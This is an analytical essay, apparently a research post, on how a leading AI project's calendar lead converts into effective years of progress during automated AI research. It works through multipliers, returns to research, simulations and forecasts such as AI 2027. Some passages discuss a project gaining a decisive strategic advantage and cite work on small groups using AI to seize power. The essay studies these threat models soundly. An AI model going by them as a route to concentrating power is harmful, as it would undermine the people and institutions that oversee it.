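Public records of algorithmic progress give less evidence of a speedup. Progress has not clearly accelerated in the contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, although AI systems have contributed several improvements, or in the strength of the chess engine Stockfish on fixed hardware. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or spending much more on their own research than anyone spends on these projects. Even so, if AI had made every kind of software research several times faster, some of these records would probably show it by now.

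### Measurements that would reveal a higher multiplier

More productivity surveys wouldn't help much. Companies could collect better evidence, and each kind would bear on a different part of the calculation:

- The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, measured every few months with the company's latest internal methods. If this falls three times as fast as it used to, software progress has sped up threefold, whatever has happened to the chip supply.
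- The division of chips between training, experiments and customers. This would show whether progress had sped up because of AI labour or because researchers had more chips to experiment with.
- How researchers spend their time. If they are busy all week with a few tasks that AI can't do, the labour multiplier is near its limit. If those tasks are themselves disappearing, it can still rise a long way.
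- Trials that give the same research problem to people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Once AI alone does as well as people with AI, human time is no longer holding that kind of work back.
- Spending on AI systems that do research, compared with spending on research staff. A sharp shift towards AI would suggest that the company gets more from another dollar of computing than from another dollar of salaries.

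Outsiders see little of this at the moment, so they will probably notice a rise in m late.

### Low, middle and high values for today

For Anthropic in late 2026, reasonable values of m are 1.3, 1.8 and 3. The last column of the table uses the simple formula above, in which software supplies half of progress and the software speed-up is the square root of the labour multiplier.

| | m | Basis | Labour multiplier needed |
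|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 | The 1.4 for all developers, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI | 2.6 |
| Middle | 1.8 | METR's doubling, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI | 7 |
| High | 3 | The top of METR's range, with all of the acceleration due to AI | 25 |

The high value looks unlikely because it requires twice the gain that Anthropic's staff report. It isn't absurd, though, since a labour multiplier of about 11 would be enough if AI also made experiments 2.3 times as efficient. The low value would also fit Tadepalli's argument, because if the pace has nearly doubled but AI is responsible for less than half of the increase, m is below 1.5.

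The middle value won't fit every company. A follower with weaker internal models probably gets less help from them, so its m may be closer to 1.3 while the leader's is 1.8. The running example assumes that both projects get the same speed-up from equally capable models, so this difference would disappear once the follower caught up with the leader's current systems.

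## Converting months of lead into years of progress

Multiplying a lead by the leader's current speed correctly converts it into years of progress only if the leader has moved at that speed for the whole lead. If the leader sped up recently, part of the gap dates from slower months, so multiplying overestimates it.

### The formula

Suppose the follower is now exactly where the leader was three months ago. The gap between them is whatever progress the leader has made since then. If L is the lag in years and m(s) is the leader's multiplier at time s, the effective lead at time t is

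G(t) = ∫ m(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

G is the lag times the leader's average multiplier over that period. The follower's multiplier affects how the gap will change, but not how large it is now.

Take three possible histories for a leader that is three months ahead.

If the multiplier stays at 10, a three-month lead is an effective lead of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years. If effective compute grew tenfold each year before automation, the leader has about 300 times the follower's effective compute.

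If the multiplier doubles every three months and now stands at 16, it was 8 three months ago. Assuming smooth growth, its average over that period was (16 − 8) / ln 2, or about 11.5, so a three-month lead is worth about 2.9 years of progress. Multiplying the current value of 16 by a quarter of a year gives 4 years, which is too high. At tenfold growth a year, that overestimate amounts to a 13-fold difference in effective compute. Averaging the first and last values is simpler and gives 12, for a lead of 3 years.

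If the research speed multiplier jumped from 1 to 10 one month ago, a three-month lead is effectively a one-year lead, because the first two months contributed two months of progress and the last month contributed ten.

The running example passes through the third case on its way to the first:

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's multiplier | Follower's multiplier | Effective lead, in years |
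|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |

The effective lead grows by nine months of progress every month until the follower speeds up too. If the lag L stays constant, the effective lead grows at a rate of m(t) − m(t − L), the leader's current multiplier minus its multiplier a time L earlier.

By the same expression, the effective lead shrinks back if the speed-up is temporary. Suppose the leader's multiplier drops back to 1 after month 6. The follower keeps its tenfold pace for another three months, and by month 9 the effective lead is a quarter of a year again. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) describes this pattern for rich and poor countries, where the extra income gap is temporary if AI boosts growth only temporarily and poor countries get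 the same boost later.

Simple multiplication is less accurate when the lead is long compared with the time the multiplier takes to double. If the multiplier doubles every three months and has reached 16, a six-month lead is an effective lead of 4.3 years, but simple multiplication gives 8. This error matters more for the United States and China, where five or six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag, than for two American companies a few weeks apart.

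A multiplier could also rise more steeply than it would by steady doubling. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with no new bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. In their model, growth gets steeper over time. On such a curve, the multiplier rises from about 4 to 10 in three months, so a three-month lead is worth about 1.5 years of progress when the multiplier reaches 10. The lead would be worth the running example's 2.5 years only later, and only if the multiplier then stayed at 10 or kept rising.

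The formula treats progress as smooth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that AI systems improve in steps, because a project has to finish one system before that system can help build the next, and a step may take months. Suppose each project finishes a new system every six months and each system is worth five years of progress at the old pace, so the average pace is still tenfold. A follower three months behind has the same generation of system as the leader half the time and is one generation behind the rest of the time. The gap in finished systems is therefore either zero or five years, and it averages the 2.5 years that the formula gives. That average may be a poor guide to what the leader can do on a particular day that the follower can't.

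At today's speeds the conversion makes little difference. With a multiplier of 1.8, the middle estimate for Anthropic in late 2026, an American lead of five or six months over China is worth nine to eleven months of progress at the old pace, and a two-month lead between American companies is worth less than four months.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The best-known use of such a conversion is in an argument about world domination. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could dominate even if AI develops like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread over many projects. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that this kind of growth ruled out domination by one project. He assumed a version of their picture that he had heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like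 the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Under that assumption, he put the chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He asks the reader to imagine the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910, and notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world at that pace, a 3-year lead should be enough when everything moves ten times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it moves a hundred times faster.

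Kokotajlo thought a project could get that far ahead and stay there, because he expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. A project also might not have to sell its inventions to survive. DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

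Kokotajlo describes a leader whose one-year advantage narrows to six months midway through the process. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. The larger figures require a pace 30 to 300 times faster. Kokotajlo says the pace keeps rising, so it might get that high, but the leader would then have spent part of the six months at a lower speed, which would reduce the average.

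He found a much larger problem himself. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the reasoning about how a leader would keep its calendar lead. It keeps the claim that the calendar lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. Under the formula, if dominance takes a fixed effective lead, a project moving ten times as fast needs a tenth of the calendar lead.

In Kokotajlo's model, a project discovers new ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use. A project with 100 private ideas is 90 ahead of one with 10, and the gap will grow because the leader discovers ideas faster. This doesn't lengthen its lead in time, though. The follower might need three years or three weeks to discover those 90 ideas, depending on how fast it is discovering ideas by then.

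In the review's analogy, two identical cars enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. Suppose each car gains 3 metres per second every second for ten seconds, until it reaches 30 metres per second.

| Moment | Distance between the cars | Time between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| The second car enters the ramp | 13.5 m | 3 s |
| The first car reaches full speed | 76.5 m | 3 s |
| The second car reaches full speed | 90 m | 3 s |

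The distance between the cars corresponds to the effective lead, and the three seconds to the calendar lead. At every moment, the distance is how far the first car has travelled in the last three seconds, and the formula gives the effective lead in research the same way. When the first car has just reached full speed, multiplying its speed by three seconds gives 90 metres, but the true distance is 76.5 metres.

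After the correction, Kokotajlo wrote to one commenter that his core argument now led to nearly the opposite of what he had claimed. If a leader produces only a small part of the progress it benefits from, he thinks keeping a three-year lead through a fast transition is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. But he thinks a very dominant project, such as a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, would probably still end up with a decisive advantage.

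Kokotajlo's 30 years shouldn't be compared directly with the 2.5-year effective lead in the running example, because his are years of general technological progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution and the effective lead is in years of recent AI progress. Nobody has worked out how to convert between the two. He also suggested testing the shrinking threshold by checking whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen as the world produced more ideas per year, but he had no data on this.

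### Whether the calendar lead stays constant

Today's lag is enough to calculate today's effective lead, but a forecast of the effective lead after full automation also requires an estimate of the lag at that time, which may differ from today's.

People often present the result as a graph with two identical rising curves, one a few months to the right of the other. As the curves get steeper, the vertical distance between them becomes enormous. Critics object that drawing the graph this way assumes the conclusion, because the horizontal distance is fixed from the start and any fixed delay produces a huge gap if the curves are steep enough. The graph doesn't show why a follower would stay the same number of months behind when each month contains ten times as much work. For instance, the delay would shrink if AI made it easier to steal a rival's code and model weights than to protect them.

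The objection is correct about the graph, but there is a separate argument for a constant delay. It uses an equation that Ord gives for how long a project takes to reach a given level. Suppose a project improves at a pace f(A) that depends only on its current level, A. The time it takes to make a small improvement is the size of the improvement divided by the pace at that level. Adding up all the small improvements between the starting level and the target gives the total time:

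t = ∫ dA / f(A)

Neither the date nor the other project appears in this sum, so a follower with the same f takes exactly as long as the leader did to climb from any level to any other, however explosive the growth. (Ord uses the equation for a different purpose, to find when growth would become infinite.) The running example's constant three-month lead therefore follows from the equation, as long as the two projects are alike, each one's pace depends only on its own level, and the leader doesn't slow down. The argument should be about whether those conditions hold, and for real projects they hold only roughly.

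Coefficient Giving derives a constant delay in another way. In its economic model, firms replace workers with machines once the machines are cheaper. The cost of machines falls at the same steady rate everywhere, but poor countries start behind because their wages are lower and machines are more expensive to run there. If a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times the frontier's, and machine costs halve every three years, the country needs a little over three halvings, or about ten years, to reach the frontier's current ratio.

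In this model the delay is constant only because machine costs fall at a constant rate. If they halved every eighteen months instead, the same tenfold disadvantage would mean a five-year delay. The follower is waiting for costs to fall, a trend it shares with the leader, so the wait gets shorter when they fall faster. This doesn't happen in Ord's equation, because each project's own level determines its pace. Much of the disagreement about constant leads seems to come from some people having the first mechanism in mind and others the second.

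In the running example, the effective lead reaches 2.5 years only because each project speeds up separately. If both became ten times faster on the same day, the effective lead would stay at a quarter of a year and the calendar lead would fall to nine days. In an intermediate case, where the lag halved to six weeks while the leader ran steadily at ten times the old pace, the effective lead would be 1.25 years. How much of their progress the projects share could therefore matter as much as the multiplier.

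Some forecasts of a constant lead rest on a prediction that opposing forces will roughly balance. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the group's scenario, in which China stays 3 to 6 months behind through 2028. It argues that more computing power helps the American leader, but algorithmic secrets leak too easily for a large gap in methods to last. The group doesn't expect this balance to be permanent. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if chip controls were poorly enforced, but it expects a strong lead until 2035 or later if they were strictly enforced. Anthropic also treats the length of the lead as something policy can change.

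Since late 2025, the frontier has been moving between 1.4 times and twice as fast as before. If followers had sped up by the same factor, their lag in months should have fallen by about 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models instead rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, although the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber skills fell. These figures are weak evidence because chip supplies and copying also changed over the same period. A constant lag is a reasonable default for a forecast of a few months, but assuming one over several years needs separate justification.

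### Common mistakes

Using the peak multiplier is probably the most common mistake. The scenario in *AI 2027* is a convenient example for applying the formula. In August 2027, the Chinese project is two months behind the American company OpenBrain. Chinese AI systems multiply the pace of research by 10, and American ones by 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, which is consistent with the Chinese project following the same path two months later.

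Multiplying two months by OpenBrain's current multiplier of 25 gives an effective lead of 50 months, or 4.2 years, but this is too high because OpenBrain has only just reached that multiplier. If the multiplier rose from 10 at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 16 over the two months, and the lead is 2.7 years. This figure counts only algorithmic progress. In the scenario, computing power supplies half of normal progress and doesn't speed up, so the lead in AI progress as a whole is about a year and a half, roughly a third of the 4.2-year estimate.

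The two-month lag also does not reliably predict how long China will take to reach OpenBrain's August level. China's project has less computing power and is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, and in the scenario the gap is more likely to lengthen than shorten.

Another mistake is to apply the leader's new speed to months before it sped up. Suppose the United States has the 12-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, and that its companies reached a tenfold pace three months ago. Nine of the twelve months passed at the old pace and three at the new one, so the lead is worth 39 months of progress at the old pace, or 3.25 years, not ten years. A 24-month lead would be worth 4.25 years. At this stage, an extra year of calendar lead adds only one year of effective lead. It would add ten only after the fast period had lasted two years.

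The last mistake is to treat effective years as time the leader can spend. A leader that is 2.5 effective years ahead in the running example can't spend 2.5 years testing its systems, because the follower will reach the leader's current level in three months. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from 2024, argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of months could be decisive, since months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. It also says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and that the leader might need to delay for six months partway through. At a steady tenfold pace, a two-month lead is worth 20 months of progress at the old pace, but a leader that stopped for six months would still lose first place after two months.

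The same confusion can arise when someone converts an effective lead back into months. The right divisor is the follower's average multiplier while it covers the gap, which may be very different from its multiplier today. In the case where the leader sped up one month ago, the effective lead is one year and the follower is still moving at the old pace. The follower needs three months to reach the leader's present level, because it reaches full automation in two months and then makes the remaining ten months of progress in one. Dividing the effective lead by the follower's current multiplier would wrongly give twelve months.

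## Forecasting whether research keeps accelerating

In the running example, the leader's multiplier jumps to ten and stays there. A real multiplier would probably keep changing, because software improvements make AI researchers more productive but also use up the easier gains, so the next improvements take more work.

Forethought uses an invented example to show how these effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next 6 papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three doublings take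 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ord notes that people who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before that point.

### The growth model

Economists describe the same competition with an equation for how much the software level, A, rises per month:

increase in A = k × (research labour)^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here k is a constant. The parallel-work exponent, λ, is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, research labour is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of research labour (which changes only the constant) and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

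growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Whether growth speeds up depends on which exponent is larger. The usual measure is the returns to research, r = λ / β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above one, stays constant if r is exactly one, and slows down if r is below one. In Forethought's invented example, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many.

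How strongly progress accelerates depends on duplicated work as well as on r. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after automation takes a month. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, each 63% as long as the last. But this calculation ignores duplicated work. Setting λ to 0.3 to account for it would make each doubling take 87% as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration.

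Progress can still be fast when r is below one. With r at 0.7, the doublings in the same example take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Estimates of r can't always be compared directly, because writers define it differently. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β. Ord's r is above one in the same cases as the r used here, but their sizes are not comparable. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, r is 2 by the definition used here and 1.15 by Ord's.

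### What r does to the lead

Suppose the two projects in the running example follow this equation once they have automated their research. The calendar lead stays at three months whatever r is. Once both have automated, the effective lead widens if r is above one, stays constant if r is one, and narrows if r is below one. The table assumes λ is 0.3 and counts a tenfold gain in software as one year of progress at the old pace.

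| Months since the leader automated | Effective lead in years, r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |

With r fixed at 1.2, the leader would make 17 years of progress in nine months. Its software would then be 10^17 times as efficient on the same chips, which is probably impossible. The last column uses a more realistic assumption, that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero after 11 orders of magnitude, when no further improvement is possible. The effective lead then never gets much above 2.7 years, and by month 6 it is shrinking.

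If the leader reached the best software its chips could run, the follower would reach the same limit three months later and the gap would close completely. After that, the leader could stay ahead only by getting more or better chips.

At month 3, when the follower automates too, the lead is worth 1.9 years if r is 0.7 and 2.9 years if r is 1.2. The difference is fairly small, given that these values of r are on opposite sides of one. Over a lead this short, the size of the initial jump matters more than r.

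### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast the software in some field improved with how fast the field's research input grew. Forethought lists Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to act from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |

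Image recognition has the best data, but even there the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate uses the number of researchers to measure research input, which is crude because it ignores changes in how good the researchers are.

Chan and colleagues rely on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They use these values to calculate a tenfold rise in pace, assuming that r stays constant. They describe the data as limited and the model as stylised.

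All these estimates come from human researchers whose supply of chips was usually growing. To get a value for AI researchers on fixed chips, someone has to adjust them. Davidson and Houlden did this for Forethought's forecast, starting from the figure for image recognition:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
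| Methods applied after the main training run bring further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines for which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The adjustments move the estimate by more than the gap between the final value and one. Without the first adjustment, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. That adjustment is among the hardest to justify, because it treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of extra ones. If AI systems smarter than any human find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have found, the true value could be much higher. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%, so the historical data only slightly favor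 acceleration.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It gets no more chips and never pauses to check that its systems are safe. They drew four inputs at random, many times over:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
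|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, reduced because research also needs chips | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden chose a deliberately cautious speed-up of 8. Surveys of AI researchers had suggested 10 to 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. They chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easier improvements before full automation.

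They are least sure how far away the limits are. They assume that training the first AI able to automate the research takes about 10^28 operations, whereas a person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, give or take two. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways to beat the human brain. For example, people see very little data in a lifetime and spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work. Brain cells also can't share what they learn as freely as parts of an artificial network can. These gains would be far larger than any on record. The biggest measured gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

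The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A "year" here means a year of total AI progress at the pace of about 2020 to 2024, when software and chips each supplied half. With the chips fixed, all progress has to come from software, so making three years of progress in four months requires software to improve at 18 times its recent pace.

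With every input at its middle value, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, which makes AI progress as a whole four times as fast. r falls below one after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, or just under two orders of magnitude. By then the pace has risen by at most about a third since the initial jump, so nearly all the acceleration comes from the jump itself. A three-month lead would be worth roughly one year of progress, compared with 2.5 years in the running example. The most extreme results require a large initial jump, a high r and distant limits together.

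A steady tenfold pace for a whole year, as in the running example, would produce ten years of progress, which is in the top fifth of the simulated outcomes. That pace looks less extreme over a few months, since about two-fifths of the runs contain a four-month period averaging ninefold or more.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but they had also raised r and moved the limits further away. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which seems right. The results are probably more useful for ruling out a thirtyfold pace lasting a year than for choosing between threefold and tenfold.

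### Is a four-month lead worth three years?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, use this forecast to estimate how much a lead is worth. They worry that a small group could use AI to seize power, and that one project might get far ahead of everyone who could stop it. They cite a 40% chance of three years' progress in the first four months after full automation. In that case, they argue, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart.

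The conversion formula confirms this for the day when a follower four months behind automates. The effective lead on that day is all the progress the leader has made since it automated, which is three years' worth whether or not the pace was steady. If a year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, the leader has a thousand times as much as the follower.

The lead may be much smaller at other times. When the leader first automates, the gap is the progress it made in its last four months before automation, or about seven months of progress at today's middle multiplier of 1.8. After the follower automates, the gap depends on the leader's most recent four months, so it shrinks if the leader has begun to slow down.

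The 40% may also be a little high for the *first* four months. Davidson and colleagues cited a forecast that was not yet published. The published simulation seems to count any period of four months or less, and in runs where progress accelerates, the fastest period comes later.

The pairs of competitors that matter most are also unlikely to be four months apart. If the leader makes three years of progress in four months at a steady pace, a two-month lead between American companies is worth a year and a half. Four months after the leader automated its research, an American lead of five or six months over China would be worth a little over three years. It would be worth 3.75 to 4.5 years if the same pace lasted for the whole lead. In the other 59% of the runs, even a four-month lead is never worth three years of progress.

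The comparison with GPT-2 and ChatGPT gives the amount of progress in three years, but not how much more these systems could do afterwards, since they would start at the level of human experts. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain in effective compute, or six years of progress, might allow a thousand times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. They suggest that a company could go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones.

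### Faster forecasts and their revision

The *Takeoff Forecast* for *AI 2027* expected a faster explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work. They put the speedup at 5 times for an AI that can do all of a company's coding, 25 for one that matches the best human researcher, 250 for one that is vastly better at AI research, and 2,000 for a general superintelligence. Their median forecast for the time from the first milestone to the last was about a year.

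The forecast's multipliers, such as 250 and 2,000, don't measure speed against the pace before automation, so putting them into the conversion formula would greatly overstate the lead. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the forecast amounts to six years of progress at the old pace in the first eight months, and perhaps four more years in the next five months. The pace is therefore between nine and ten times the old one in both periods, while the forecast's multiplier rises 400-fold. They estimate about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than this.

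Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since become less confident that software progress alone would keep accelerating. Their newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It compares how quickly AI improves at this with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With median inputs and no other improvements, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the old forecast.

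The change comes mainly from a new estimate of how quickly research taste improves, based on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. Sherburn's tests have since provided more direct evidence, but it is mixed because models' efficiency with experiments has recently improved much faster than their final results.

A slowdown in this part of the model doesn't rule out a rapid explosion, because the model also includes growth in chips and better coding. After adjusting the model's results by judgement, Lifland puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

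In February 2025, Greenblatt's median guess was five to six orders of magnitude of software progress in the first year after full automation. At the usual conversion of one order of magnitude per year, that is five to six years of progress. His range was very wide, and at the 25th percentile progress would be barely faster than before automation.

### Gains that depended on larger computers

A more basic objection is that past software progress may be a poor guide to progress on fixed chips. One writer makes this case in Epoch AI's newsletter, as a personal opinion and not the group's. The writer thinks software progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, although anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. Some earlier estimates of r assumed threefold. Correcting them would raise r several times over and make an explosion look much more likely.

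But some new methods save more compute the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two innovations, which became so valuable because companies kept training larger models. Researchers who estimate r attribute the gain to research effort. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to find improvements that don't depend on larger training runs, and r could turn out much lower than the historical data suggest.

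The extrapolation is the weak point, since the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 operations. Better training data could also explain the rapid software progress. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. That method needs a larger model, so it can't push the frontier forward by itself. But AI researchers might be able to keep improving data and training tasks without more chips. Whether past gains came from scale or from data therefore matters a lot for r. The newsletter's writer thinks both were important, and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

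The need for data could also make the lead uneven across fields. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can quickly test which changes to AI software work, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. A leader could then be three years ahead in AI research but much less far ahead in designing medicines.

Davidson and Houlden mention that the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are even more sceptical, and doubt the explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right and chips are fixed, the effective lead can't grow by more than about a year, and it disappears within three months of the leader running out of improvements.

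Training time could also limit the acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement between generations. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the results hardly changed. Training time therefore seems to matter more at the very end of an explosion than in its first year.

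The next table converts forecasts to the same units where possible, counting one order of magnitude as one year of progress. The last column multiplies the average pace by three months.

| Forecast | Progress after automation | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | About 10 years in 13 months | 2.3 years |
| Greenblatt, median | 5 to 6 years in a year | 1.3 to 1.5 years |
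| Davidson and Houlden, 57% chance | At least 3 years in a year | At least 0.75 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, 18% chance | At least 10 years in a year | At least 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, 15% chance | At least 5 years in a year | At least 1.25 years |

The comparison is rough. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure from the point when AI can do all the coding, which may be before full automation. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that software alone already improves tenfold a year. If so, an order of magnitude is worth less than a year of total progress, and its figure should be lower. Still, the forecasts differ less than one might expect from the arguments about them. Apart from the most sceptical, they put a three-month lead at between nine months and two and a half years of progress. The running example's 2.5 years is at the top of that range, and roughly 1 to 1.5 years is a better central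 estimate for isolated projects with equal chips.

### Evidence that could change the forecasts

The most useful evidence would probably come from experiments with limited compute. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests comparing old and new methods in larger training runs, and observing how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. If new methods kept producing large gains without larger runs, the main argument against a high r would be much weaker. If the gains mostly disappeared, forecasts that take r from historical data would have to come down.

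Chan and colleagues raise a closely related uncertainty about whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. A company could test this by having AI systems predict from small experiments which methods will work at full scale. Repeated success would be good evidence for the people who expect an explosion.

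*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls for regular, reliable measurements of how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo also wants to know how steadily AI systems keep improving their results when given more time, compared with humans. But in December 2025 he expected little new evidence about the explosion itself within a year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more. METR's work at Anthropic has since shown that research can speed up considerably before full automation, but not whether it would keep accelerating afterwards with a fixed supply of chips.

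A leader could eventually measure directly whether its research is accelerating by timing successive doublings of its own software, but the answer might come too late to help it plan. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Ordinary variation between projects would hide a change that small for months, so a leader three months ahead could lose its whole lead before it found out.

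## Adjusting for unequal computing power

The forecasts above assume that the two projects have equal computing power, which few rivals have. The difference matters more once AI systems do the research, because a project can then have as many AI researchers as its chips can run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define an AI that can do all of a company's coding partly by how much computing power it needs. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 copies, which could do as much coding as 900,000 people working at the best coder's speed. Hiring another 1,000 people would add about 0.1% to that, but doubling the chips would double it. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate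 that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models.

The same stock of chips runs both the AI researchers and their experiments, so it is a better measure of research effort than headcount.

Today's companies have only partly automated AI research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices customers pay. But at Anthropic, AI-driven research used only about 12% of research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). While that share is so low, the number and quality of human staff still matter.

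### Counting research effort in chips

Compute-weighted effort is the amount of computing a project uses for research, whether to run AI researchers, test their ideas or train new models. It leaves out how efficiently the software uses the chips, because the software level, A, already covers that.

Comparing two projects' computing power starts with converting their chips to a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

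The next step is to count only the chips that do research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours of every job and separate research that improves capabilities from other research, serving customers, checking for misuse and idle time. In its example of a company's accounts, capabilities research takes 64% of the chip-hours.

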